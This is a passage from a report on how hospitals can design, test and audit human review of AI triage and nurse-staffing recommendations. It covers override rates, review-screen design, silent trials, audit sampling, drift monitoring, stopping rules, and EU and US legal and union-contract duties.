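| "The software defers to you" | The software found nothing urgent |
| "Level 2 not ruled out. Check for new confusion before he goes to the waiting room." | He needs a check now |

Jabbour and colleagues tested only a version of the second wording, and the third is a suggestion. A department could compare several wordings on past cases before choosing one. It should count missed urgent patients separately from overall accuracy.

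### Why an override is not always an improvement

The largest study of triage software in live use suggests that it would be a mistake to judge reviewers by how often they override the software. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, by Taylor and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, compared 174,648 visits to three American emergency departments before and after they introduced the software. With the software, nurses at triage identified 83.1% of the patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8%, or 43 more in every 1,000 such patients.

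According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support (2026)*, an economic follow-up, the tool estimates the patient's risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of hospital admission. If either of the first two risks is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the risk of admission guides the choice among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short plain-language explanation and can choose a different level.

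The nurses found more of the sickest patients without rating a larger share of visits as urgent. The follow-up's figures imply that the share of visits at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. But this was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so other changes in the departments could have contributed. Taylor and colleagues also didn't follow patients after they left the department, so it's unknown whether the better triage improved their health. Several of the follow-up's researchers work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer.

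Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation. *What if AI ran ER triage? (2025)* quotes the paper's finding that nurses with high agreement rates generally did better than the software alone, while those with low rates always did worse. A nurse who agreed every time would do as well as the software. So if the groups saw similar patients, the high-agreement nurses must have outperformed it in the few cases where they disagreed, and the low-agreement nurses must have made many recommendations worse.

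Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may have had better clinical judgement to begin with, which helped them recognise when the software was right. Telling nurses to agree more therefore might not improve their triage.

Suppose two reviewers each see 100 triggered recommendations, of which 25 are wrong. The first changes 30, correcting 15 errors but replacing 15 correct recommendations with wrong ones, so 25 are still wrong. The second changes 14, correcting 12 errors and introducing two, which leaves 15 wrong. A hospital that rewarded overrides would favour the first reviewer, even though only the second reduced the number of errors.

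In another study, by Nover and colleagues (2025), triage nurses predicted whether patients would be admitted. According to Epocrates' summary, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a model 85.4%, and combining the two was no better than using the model alone. DHInsights reports that the nurses could answer only yes or no, which may have left out much of what they knew, and that the model ran offline without affecting care. The study also tested predictions of admission, which is not the same as urgency. Still, a reviewer is likely to help most when she contributes a fact that the software lacks, such as the daughter's remark about confusion, and least when she only judges the same data again.

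### A warning from health insurance

Reviewers can also work too fast to check the decisions they sign. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each test or treatment with a list of accepted diagnoses, and former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

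Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that the process used simple matching software, not AI, and covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the process took place after treatment, so no patient was denied care, and that denials under this process made up less than 1% of its claims. The statement gave no figure for how long a review took.

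Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged that the speed of her reviews counted towards raises and bonuses, Managed Healthcare Executive reports. Cigna said it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors. A hospital could easily create such an incentive, and a rushed review there could leave a heart attack untreated, which is worse than an unpaid bill. Hospitals should avoid judging reviewers by cases per hour, and their software shouldn't let reviewers accept several high-harm recommendations with one click.

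### Four ways to design the review

A better review usually takes longer, and in a busy department even a small increase can cause a long queue. The table applies the earlier queue formula to one nurse who gets six cases an hour and normally spends six minutes on each. The extra times are illustrative.

| Design | Extra time per case | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | None | 9 minutes |
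| Show the reason for the trigger | 15 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Judgement before the recommendation | 1 minute | 16 minutes |
| Required evidence | 2 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Second reader for every case | 6 minutes of another nurse's time | At least 9 minutes |

With only 1.5 cases an hour, two extra minutes per case would lengthen the average wait from one minute to two. A department that wants thorough reviews should therefore keep its trigger rate low.

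*Showing the reason for the trigger* takes little work, and a randomised trial supports a similar measure. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group with the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

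The physicians got both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. A traffic light could also do harm by showing green for a wrong recommendation if the other models made the same mistake. In triage, a specific reason such as "pulse and breathing rate both above the level 2 limits" is probably more useful than a colour, because the nurse can check it.

With *judgement before the recommendation*, the reviewer records her own choice of level before she sees the software's, so the recommendation cannot influence her first choice. Reading the case first without recording a choice is not enough. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment read each case before the predictions appeared, and wrong predictions still made them less accurate. None of these vignette experiments tested whether recording a judgement first would have prevented this. The reviewer may also abandon a correct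 judgement when she sees that the software disagrees, so the system should keep both her answers.

*Required evidence* means the reviewer can't close the case until she enters something she found out herself, such as a repeat pulse or the patient's answer when asked what day it is. Requiring a reason for an override is weaker, because she can type one without seeing the patient. Required evidence is the only one of the four designs that deals directly with missing information, but experiments using written cases can't test it well because participants have no patient to examine. A nurse in a hurry may invent the answer, so where possible the hospital should ask for evidence that creates a separate record, such as a new reading from the monitor.

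A *second reader* judges the case without seeing the first reader's answer. If the two disagree, a third person decides. If each reader independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. They will catch fewer if they rely on the same misleading record, because both could believe the ticked "alert" box.

The second reader also needs to be independent. One of the patients in ProPublica's report appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for a vitamin D test, and another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside doctor then reviewed the medical record and found the test necessary. One case proves little about second readers in general, but it would be sensible for a hospital to choose one who doesn't report to the first. Because this design doubles the staff time, it suits rare decisions that are hard to reverse, such as moving a nurse off intensive care.

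For most high-harm triage cases, it is reasonable to require reviewers to record one piece of evidence and to make their own judgement before they see the automated decision. They can do both during the same visit to the patient. Where an error would do moderate harm, it is probably enough to tell reviewers clearly why the rule triggered a review.

### What a staffing reviewer must be able to do

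A staffing reviewer may see that five nurses are too few, but that helps patients only if she can change the number of nurses or the amount of work. If the surgical ward in the earlier example really had to give up its sixth nurse for the twelve-hour shift, the manager would have these options. All figures are illustrative.

| Action | Hours available | Hours required | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept five nurses | 60 | 76 | 79% |
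| Call in a nurse for the whole shift | 72 | 76 | 95% |
| Call in a nurse who arrives four hours late | 68 | 76 | 89% |
| Close two beds when patients go home after four hours | 60 | 73.3 | 82% |
| Delay two operations | 60 | 66.5 | 90% |

The two patients who go home need little nursing, so closing their beds barely helps. The two delayed patients would have needed six hours and three and a half hours of care after surgery, and keeping them off the ward is just enough to bring it back to the hospital's 90% limit. But a surgeon has to confirm that they can safely wait longer for their operations. With the nurse who arrives late, the ward is still slightly below the limit, and for the first four hours it is as short-staffed as before.

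*Calling in staff* requires a current list of who is available and permission to pay overtime or agency rates without another manager's approval. *Closing beds* requires control over new admissions, because otherwise the emergency department may fill the beds within an hour. *Delaying admissions* requires a direct line to the responsible surgeon or physician, and enough notice to act before the patient is in the anaesthetic room. The hospital should put these powers in writing, name who holds them on every shift, and require other departments to comply.

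When none of these actions is possible, the reviewer needs to be able to pass the decision to a senior executive, who either finds help or accepts the risk under their own name. Otherwise the ward is in the position described in the complaints about Timpani, where the problem is obvious and nobody can be found to fix it.

### Two review screens

Both screens are invented and use the earlier cases.

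The senior nurse's first screen shows the age, complaint, vital signs and NEWS2 score of 6 for the man with the cough, but hides the software's level. Below these details is a prompt: "Not recorded: whether he is behaving normally. Ask him what day it is, and ask someone who knows him." The screen has a space for the answers and a button for each of the five levels, with none preselected. A clock at the top shows the deadline: "In a monitored bay as level 2 since 09:40. If there is no answer by 09:50, this case goes to the emergency physician."

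The nurse enters "Thinks it is Sunday; daughter says muddled since breakfast" and chooses level 2. The second screen appears only after she has chosen. It reads, "The software recommended level 3 and gave a 34% probability that he needs level 1 or 2. Its inputs did not include the confusion." She can keep level 2 or change it, using buttons of equal size. The screen also shows his new NEWS2 score of 9 beside a button that calls the emergency team. If she had chosen level 3 on the first screen, she would still have had to enter what the patient and his daughter said.

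The duty manager's screen shows the recommendation immediately because the shortage it would cause triggered the review: "Surgical ward, 07:00 to 19:00. The software recommends five nurses. They would provide 60 of the 76 hours required (79%, below the 90% minimum). All six nurses stay until you answer." Below this, the screen shows facts that the total doesn't reflect: "Patients were last scored at 05:00. Two of the five nurses have never worked on this ward."

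The screen then prompts her to phone the nurse in charge and enter one thing the figures don't show. She can keep six nurses, call someone in, close beds, delay admissions or accept five. For each option, the screen shows the resulting cover on this ward and on the one that needs the sixth nurse. If she calls someone in, all six nurses stay on the ward until the replacement confirms an arrival time.

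## Testing the triggers and watching them in use

A hospital can test its triggers in four stages: replaying them on past cases, running them silently on live data, using them on one unit, and extending them to other units. Before each stage, it should write down the limits the results must meet, because people who have spent months on a system will be tempted to accept whatever results they get.

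| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Roughly how often the triggers fire, and which known errors they catch | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| Silent trial | Trigger rate and missed errors under present conditions | How reviewers behave, or whether reviews help |
| One unit | Waiting times, corrections and new mistakes | Results on other units, and rare harms |
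| Wider use | Differences between units, and slow changes | What would have happened without the software, unless some units start later |

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the triggers may use only what staff had entered by the time of each recommendation. If the nurse recorded at 09:50 that the man with the cough was confused, a replay of the 09:40 recommendation about him must leave that out. The replay must also include any quiet period after an alert. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, a quiet period made the sepsis model little better than guessing.

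Replay is useful for rare errors because a hospital can collect several years of them. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, combined replay with a silent run at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. Their software looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays, and the trusts had to choose which findings should move a patient up the reporting queue. They measured how many cancers each rule would catch by replaying 1,282 X-rays from patients with lung cancer, and how much work each rule would create by running the software silently on 13,802 X-rays requested by GPs.

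| Rule | Findings that trigger priority | Cancers caught | GP X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority findings over five times as common with cancer | 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| Clinicians' selection | 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All high-priority findings | 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The clinicians' selection flagged twice as many X-rays as the shortest list and caught 65 more of the 1,282 cancers. Using all 41 findings would have caught only another 18. But the clinicians chose their list after seeing how common each finding was in both sets of X-rays, and the study then tested the list on the same X-rays, which overstates its performance. The researchers, who included staff of the companies supplying the software and its platform, also did not follow up the GP patients and instead assumed that 1% had a detectable cancer.

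### Running the triggers silently

In a silent trial, the software and its triggers run on live data, but nobody sees the results or acts on them. *The silent trial* (2022) describes one for a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model had scored 0.90 for ranking patients correctly, but on its first live cases it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

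The drop is often much smaller. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran a warning system silently for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. Every half hour it estimated each child's risk of an emergency such as cardiac arrest or unplanned intubation. There were 99 such emergencies among 1,005 patients. The system warned of 73% of those events one to 24 hours ahead, compared with 80% in an earlier replay. The fall could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 81%. The alert rate hardly changed, rising from 0.20 to 0.21 per patient per day.

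In the trial, the events the system missed typically happened about 25 hours after the child arrived, compared with 151 hours for those it detected. A triage department should check for the same weakness, because nearly all its patients have just arrived. During the trial, doctors and nurses still had their existing warning tool, which caught 39% of the events, and their twice-daily team meetings, which caught 23%. Comparing new triggers with what staff already do is more informative than comparing them with nothing.

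Even simple rules should first run silently to measure how often they trigger. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes three emergency department alerts about palliative care that ran silently for four weeks in 2018. They fired 844 times in about 9,000 visits, so the team knew the likely workload before launch. For staffing software, the forecasts need testing too. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital stored length-of-stay predictions for 1,052 admissions to its heart services over six months without showing them to clinicians, and checked the results month by month.

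*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that a silent trial also record missing data, delays and how often the software encounters patients it can't handle. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials but no formal guidelines for them. Most reported technical accuracy, but far fewer checked the software's output against the patient's actual condition.

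Nobody reviews anything during a silent trial, so it can't show whether reviewers will answer within ten minutes, accept wrong recommendations or stop reading alerts by the end of a shift.

### Starting on one unit

*Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (2025) points out that randomised trials are hard to run in emergency triage, where asking for consent may be impractical and the trial could delay care. A hospital can still introduce the triggers one unit at a time, in random order if possible, and compare the units already using them with those that are not yet using them.

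As an illustration, reasonable limits for the first unit might be a trigger rate between 10% and 18%, a start within ten minutes for 95% of urgent reviews, at least 15% of triggered recommendations found to be wrong, and no serious harm from a missed error. The unit should meet all of these limits for eight weeks, including nights and weekends, before a second unit starts. If the first unit volunteered, its staff are probably keener than most, so the second should have to meet the same limits.

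### Errors that no trigger caught

Reviewers see only triggered recommendations. If a hospital checks only those, it can calculate how many alerts were correct but not how many errors took effect without review. It could have an excellent record of corrections while missing most of the dangerous cases. To estimate how many errors it misses, it has to have experienced staff judge a random sample of untriggered recommendations.

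If they find no errors among n cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate p at which a run of n correct cases would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

With 300 clean cases the bound is about 1%, and with 480 it is 0.62%. One error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. In the invented department with 240 recommendations a day, the broad trigger leaves about 213 unreviewed, so a bound of 1% would allow about two missed errors a day. These bounds hold only if the auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 80%, the true bound after 300 clean cases is about 1.25%.

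Auditing one untriggered recommendation in twenty would give this department 300 cases in four weeks. If two auditors independently reviewed every case, at six minutes per case, they would need 60 hours altogether. For staffing recommendations, an outside nurse has to rescore the ward the same day, because the patients will have changed by the following week. Shifts on the same ward tend to have the same problems, so the hospital would learn less from 300 shifts on a few wards than from 300 unrelated cases.

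Li and colleagues used a good audit method for their opioid software. They randomly selected 110 flagged and 110 unflagged patients, and two doctors judged each record blind. The doctors also read the free-text notes, which the software didn't use. They didn't judge patients they had treated. When the two doctors disagreed, two senior physicians decided.

When most visits go unflagged, even a low error rate among them can mean that the trigger misses more patients than it catches. The software flagged only 3.26% of visits, and 95.7% of its answers in the unflagged group were correct. In 10,000 visits, that means 326 flags, of which about 291 are correct, and 9,674 unflagged visits, of which about 420 involve a missed patient. Because missed patients outnumber correct flags, the software's sensitivity is only about 40%.

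### Sampling more where errors do more harm

A purely random sample contains few of the patients an error would hurt most. Recommendations in the department's mandatory categories already go to a reviewer, but some untriggered groups, such as older people with abdominal pain, are still riskier than others. The next table shows two ways to divide 480 audits among 20,000 untriggered recommendations. The bounds apply if the auditors find no errors.

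| Harm if wrong | Untriggered | Audits in proportion | Upper bound | Audits weighted by harm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 48 | 6% | 300 | 1% |
| Moderate | 8,000 | 192 | 1.5% | 120 | 2.5% |
| Low | 10,000 | 240 | 1.2% | 60 | 4.9% |

The department learns much more about the high-harm group from the weighted sample, and less about cases such as sprained ankles. It must then undo the weighting to get an overall error rate. If the auditors find three errors in the high-harm sample, one in the moderate sample and none in the low one, the estimated totals are 20, 67 and 0, or 0.4% of all 20,000. Dividing the four errors by the 480 audits would give 0.8%, about twice the weighted estimate. The estimate of 67 is based on a single case, so the department should also report the range for each group.

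### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | Triggered recommendations as a share of all | A steady total can hide one trigger that has stopped working |
| Positive predictive value | Share of triggered recommendations that a second judge finds wrong | It can be high because the trigger catches only obvious errors |
| Missed errors | Random audits of untriggered recommendations | A small sample can miss a serious problem |
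| Waiting time | From the trigger to the reviewer's answer | A short average can hide a few very long waits |
| Share changed | Recommendations the reviewer changes, as a share of those triggered | It counts bad changes as well as good ones |
| Outcomes after changes | Later triage level, emergency transfer, missed care or death | Treatment may have altered the outcome |

A trigger's positive predictive value should be read alongside its sensitivity, the share of deteriorations it catches. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a live test on 2,625 hospital patients, with 86 deteriorations. The model's red alert was correct 60% of the time, compared with 16% for a NEWS2 score of 7 or more, but it caught only 14% of the deteriorations, while NEWS2 caught 38%. A hospital that compared the two only on positive predictive value would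 choose the red alert, even though it missed about 74 of the 86 deteriorations.

Hospitals should also break down each measure by patient group and time of day. Suppose 5% of 1,000 reviews miss the time limit, which meets the department's target. If 800 of those reviews happen during the day and 3% of them are late, 13% of the 200 night reviews are late. Comparisons between patient groups involve small numbers. Tweedy and colleagues compared their system's sensitivity by sex, race, ethnicity and insurance, but only 14 of the 62 patients with events were Hispanic, so they could have detected only a large difference. A hospital should pool several months of data before concluding that its triggers work equally well for everyone.

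### When treatment makes a correct trigger look false

If a review leads to effective treatment, the patient doesn't deteriorate, and the record looks the same as after a false alarm. Suppose a trigger fires for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 100 would deteriorate without help. Reviews prevent deterioration in 18 of the 30, so only 12 deteriorate. Another 20 deteriorate among the 900 untriggered patients.

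| | Without treatment prompted by reviews | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 30 of 100 (30%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Sensitivity | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Untriggered patients who stayed well | 880 of 900 (98%) | 880 of 900 (98%) |

A trigger appears less accurate when the reviews it prompts work better. In simulations reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65% once alerts had raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. A hospital that responded by raising its threshold would remove the reviews that were helping.

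Ansari and colleagues propose adding back the outcomes that treatment prevented. In this example, treatment prevents deterioration in 1.8% of all patients and the trigger fires for 10%, so the corrected positive predictive value is 12% + 1.8%/10% = 30%. This requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which a hospital may not have. The hospital could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients, but that is hard to justify once staff rely on them.

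The simplest solution for triage is to have auditors judge which level the patient needed from the information available at the time. If the man with the cough gets antibiotics quickly and recovers, level 2 was still right. Similarly, if the duty manager keeps a sixth nurse on the surgical ward and no medicine is late, the ward still needed 76 hours. This problem affects the audit of untriggered cases less, since no review has changed their care.

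### Signs that something has failed

| Sign | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The share of recommendations changed falls to zero | Automation bias, better software, or a screen that doesn't save changes | Give reviewers past cases with known errors, and try to save a change |
| Reviews get shorter late in shifts | Fatigue or a growing queue | Have a second nurse judge early and late cases blind |
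| A trigger vanishes after a software update | A renamed field, a faulty list of codes, or a rule left switched off | Run invented patients who should set off each trigger |
| The trigger rate doubles or halves | New hospital policy, an epidemic, or a change in the data | Compare inputs before and after, and ask the staff |
| Most cases end with the safe default | Too few reviewers, or alerts going to the wrong person | Follow ten alerts from start to finish |
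| Staffing triggers stop on one busy ward | Out-of-date acuity scores or an altered staffing plan | Rescore the ward and check the change log |

A trigger that has stopped firing is easy to overlook because nobody complains about it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in drug alerts, some of which stopped alerts from firing. A common cause was an error in the lists of codes that the rules used. If a trigger normally fires 36 times a day, counting alerts will soon show that it has stopped. But a trigger that normally fires twice a week has a 14% chance of staying silent for a whole week even when it is working, so staff need to test it with the invented patients after every update.

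*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, looking for any whose daily frequency had at least doubled or halved. One alert, which warns staff when a patient's isolation precautions don't match the infection, became much more frequent in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no software change, but the rise coincided with the end of universal masking for Covid-19. The override rate was 95.3% for the three alerts that surged and 95.0% for the most-overridden stable alerts, so it wouldn't have identified the problem on its own.

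### Drift and software updates

Software may gradually become less accurate as patients and hospital practice change, for example during a flu epidemic, even if the software itself stays the same. This is called *drift*. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 suitable studies of AI after development, few of them from live use. In one, important changes in the data caused no obvious fall in overall performance. In another, the model still ranked patients about as well as before but its calibration got worse, which would matter greatly for a trigger based on probabilities.

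A control chart can separate drift in the trigger rate from ordinary variation. If a department makes 240 recommendations a day and its trigger rate is 15%, it expects 36 reviews a day, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. Control limits three standard deviations either side of that average are 19 and 53. If the rate rises to 18%, the average day has 43 reviews, well within these limits. The average week, however, has 302 reviews, just above the weekly limit of 296. The department should therefore chart both daily and weekly counts, and allow for any weekdays that are busier than the rest.

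Outcomes such as death within 30 days arrive too late to give a quick warning. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier result, such as survival to five days. In triage, this could be the share of patients not flagged for review whom nurses move to a more urgent level within an hour.

### Who may change a threshold

The software's behaviour depends on more than the model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the version in use, recording the data and other software it depends on, and reassessing performance whenever someone retrains the model, changes a threshold or alters how data enter it. A vendor's update should therefore go through replay and a short silent run before it is used in patient care, even if the vendor calls it minor.

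A named senior clinician and a safety lead, neither of them responsible for the staffing budget, should both approve any permanent threshold change. Nurses in charge can be allowed to lower a threshold immediately so that more cases get a review, provided reviewers can handle the extra cases. They should be able to raise it only within the limits already approved for busy hours.

The record of each change needs the old and new values, the software version, the reason, the approvers, when the change took effect, the replay results, the expected trigger rate and how to reverse the change. It should also give a date for comparing the expected rate with the actual one.

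### When to stop the software

The nurse in charge should be able to stop the software immediately, without committee approval, if a mandatory trigger fails its test, the data feed breaks down, or reviewers can no longer answer within the safe time. A serious injury after a recommendation that did not trigger review should also pause that type of recommendation until somebody has investigated. Restarting needs the same approval as a threshold change.

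Audits need a numerical rule. If the department accepts at most 1% missed errors, it could apply the following to each audit of 300 cases:

- No errors: continue.
- One to six errors: enlarge the audit and look for a common cause.
- Seven or more: restrict the software at once.

If the true rate were exactly 1%, seven or more errors would appear by chance in about 3% of audits. Over twelve monthly audits, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about one in three. The department should accept this risk, because restricting the software for a few days usually does less harm than leaving a failed trigger in place. It should also act on a single error if that error nearly killed someone.

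*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as possible responses, depending on the risk. Restriction might mean using the triage software only for minor injuries, or having a nurse review every recommendation. Withdrawal means that nurses triage and roster without the software, which is safe only if the hospital has kept enough trained staff and rehearsed the change.

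## Meeting legal and contractual duties

Few laws specify which recommendations a hospital must send to a reviewer. Most relevant laws regulate the software's supplier, require that a competent person can intervene, or reserve a particular decision for a human. A hospital with well-designed triggers can therefore still break the law, most easily when no trigger fires.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system.

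Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every output, so a hospital could base its oversight on triggers. But the nurse must also be able to change a triage level that no trigger has flagged.

Article 26 covers the hospital as the system's user. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and tell staff and their representatives before using it at work. The hospital must also follow the supplier's instructions, so if these require a nurse to confirm every triage level, it can't use its own triggers to have nurses confirm only 15% of them.

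The Act's list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that prioritises emergency calls. Staffing software is on the list only if it fits the employment category, which includes allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. Software that gives a nurse fewer weekend shifts because she often calls in sick does this, but a forecast of required hours doesn't. Software that matches nurses to shifts by skills and preferences, as HCA says Timpani does, is harder to classify, so a European hospital should get legal advice before assuming the Act doesn't apply.

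None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. Triage software can belong to both groups, so a hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

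Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A triage level that keeps someone with chest pain in the waiting room probably qualifies. The exceptions are narrow for health data. The safest arrangement is for the triage nurse to decide every level, with the software's advice, and for triggers to bring in a second person. If levels that trigger no review take effect without a human decision, the hospital needs a specific legal basis.

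### When triage software is a medical device in the United States

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It advises a health professional, not a patient.
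- It lets that professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The agency generally treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a clinician who must act within minutes may have no time to check the software's reasoning. Emergency triage software will therefore often be a device even if it explains every triage level it assigns. A symptom app for patients can't use this exemption.

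Adding a senior nurse's review doesn't change the classification, which depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. If the software is a device, the hospital must tell the manufacturer about any death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, and must also report deaths to the FDA. The FDA usually doesn't regulate rostering software because the law excludes administrative support.

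A separate federal law entitles anyone who asks for care at an emergency department to a screening examination by qualified staff. Triage doesn't count as that examination. Software may help decide who is seen first, but a low urgency level doesn't justify sending a patient away unexamined.

### American rules on staffing

The strictest federal rule on nurse assignments, section 482.23 of the Medicare regulations, requires a registered nurse to assign each patient's nursing care according to the patient's needs and the skills of the available staff. Software can propose that a nurse take beds 4 to 7, but a registered nurse must make the assignment, whether or not a rule triggers a review.

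The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits many American hospitals, included nurse staffing in its National Performance Goals for 2026, as Wells, McIntyre and Boston-Leary describe in *The pursuit of equity in nurse staffing and AI*. Goal 12 concerns whether a hospital has enough competent staff for its patients but sets no nurse-to-patient ratio. A hospital could help show that it meets the goal with records of the hours required and available on each shift. A manager's approval of a short-staffed roster would not help, because it would prove only that she had seen the roster.

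The American Nurses Association has publicly supported a federal bill on minimum ratios since 2023, but Congress hasn't passed it. States have gone further:

| State rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, nurse ratios | In force | Hospitals stay within fixed limits on patients per nurse |
| Washington, staffing plans | In force | A hospital reports any month in which fewer than 80% of nurse assignments complied with its plan |
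| California, AB 3030 | In force since January 2025 | Clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients carry a notice and a way to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them |
| Texas, SB 1188 | In force since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis review the records it creates and tell patients about it |
| California, SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 | A licensed professional makes an insurer's decisions to refuse or change care on grounds of medical necessity |
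| California, automated-decision rules | Apply from January 2027 | Businesses give notice before software alone makes certain decisions, including assigning work |

SB 1120's rules on AI apply to health insurers and don't cover a hospital's triage levels or rosters.

The last rule in the table is the most relevant to staffing reviews because it defines human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A manager who approves 520 shift assignments in an hour would find it hard to show that she had analysed each one in this way. The rule comes from California's privacy law for businesses, so it generally applies to companies such as HCA but not to non-profit hospitals.

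### What nurses' contracts add

Union contracts can give nurses rights that these laws don't. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that National Nurses United, the union behind several of these contracts, is more critical of AI than most American unions but accepts that it could help its members. In a survey of more than 1,000 nurses that Wells and colleagues cite, 19% said AI shouldn't be used in patient care at all, while 39% named staffing and scheduling as an area where it could help.

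Some contracts give nurses influence over software before hospitals introduce it. In October 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals in six states ratified three-year contracts that, their union said, would give them a say in how HCA introduces technology such as AI. HCA responded that it already worked closely with its doctors and nurses on new technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. In 2025, nurses at Northwell's South Shore hospital won the right to review AI before its introduction, which Kane, the executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), called a first for a nurses' contract in the state. A nurse who disagrees with a triage level during a shift needs a separate right to override the software.

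Schreiber (2026) reports in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* that the hospital's 2026 contract lets a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation use her own clinical judgement. He writes for the World Socialist Web Site, which opposed the deal, but he quotes parts of the contract. Under this clause, the senior nurse could move the man with the cough to level 2 without asking anyone, but she wouldn't gain a monitored bay to put him in or enough time to notice his confusion.

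The protection for jobs is weaker. If AI "directly causes" a fall in the number of employees, the hospital and the union must "meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts," but the clause doesn't stop the hospital from cutting the jobs.

At Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh, a union of about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners ratified a contract on 26 October 2026. It includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which the union says protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). For rosters, protecting the ratios probably matters more, because a nurse can correctly judge that her ward is short-staffed and still not get another nurse.

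A contractual right also has to be enforceable. Schreiber reports that an arbitrator awarded NewYork-Presbyterian nurses about $400,000 for staffing violations in early 2026, but the hospital appealed and refused to pay in the meantime. A reviewer on a night shift needs an answer within minutes, so a contract should name someone on duty who can settle disputes immediately, and it should reserve arbitration for repeated breaches.

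### The Montefiore dispute

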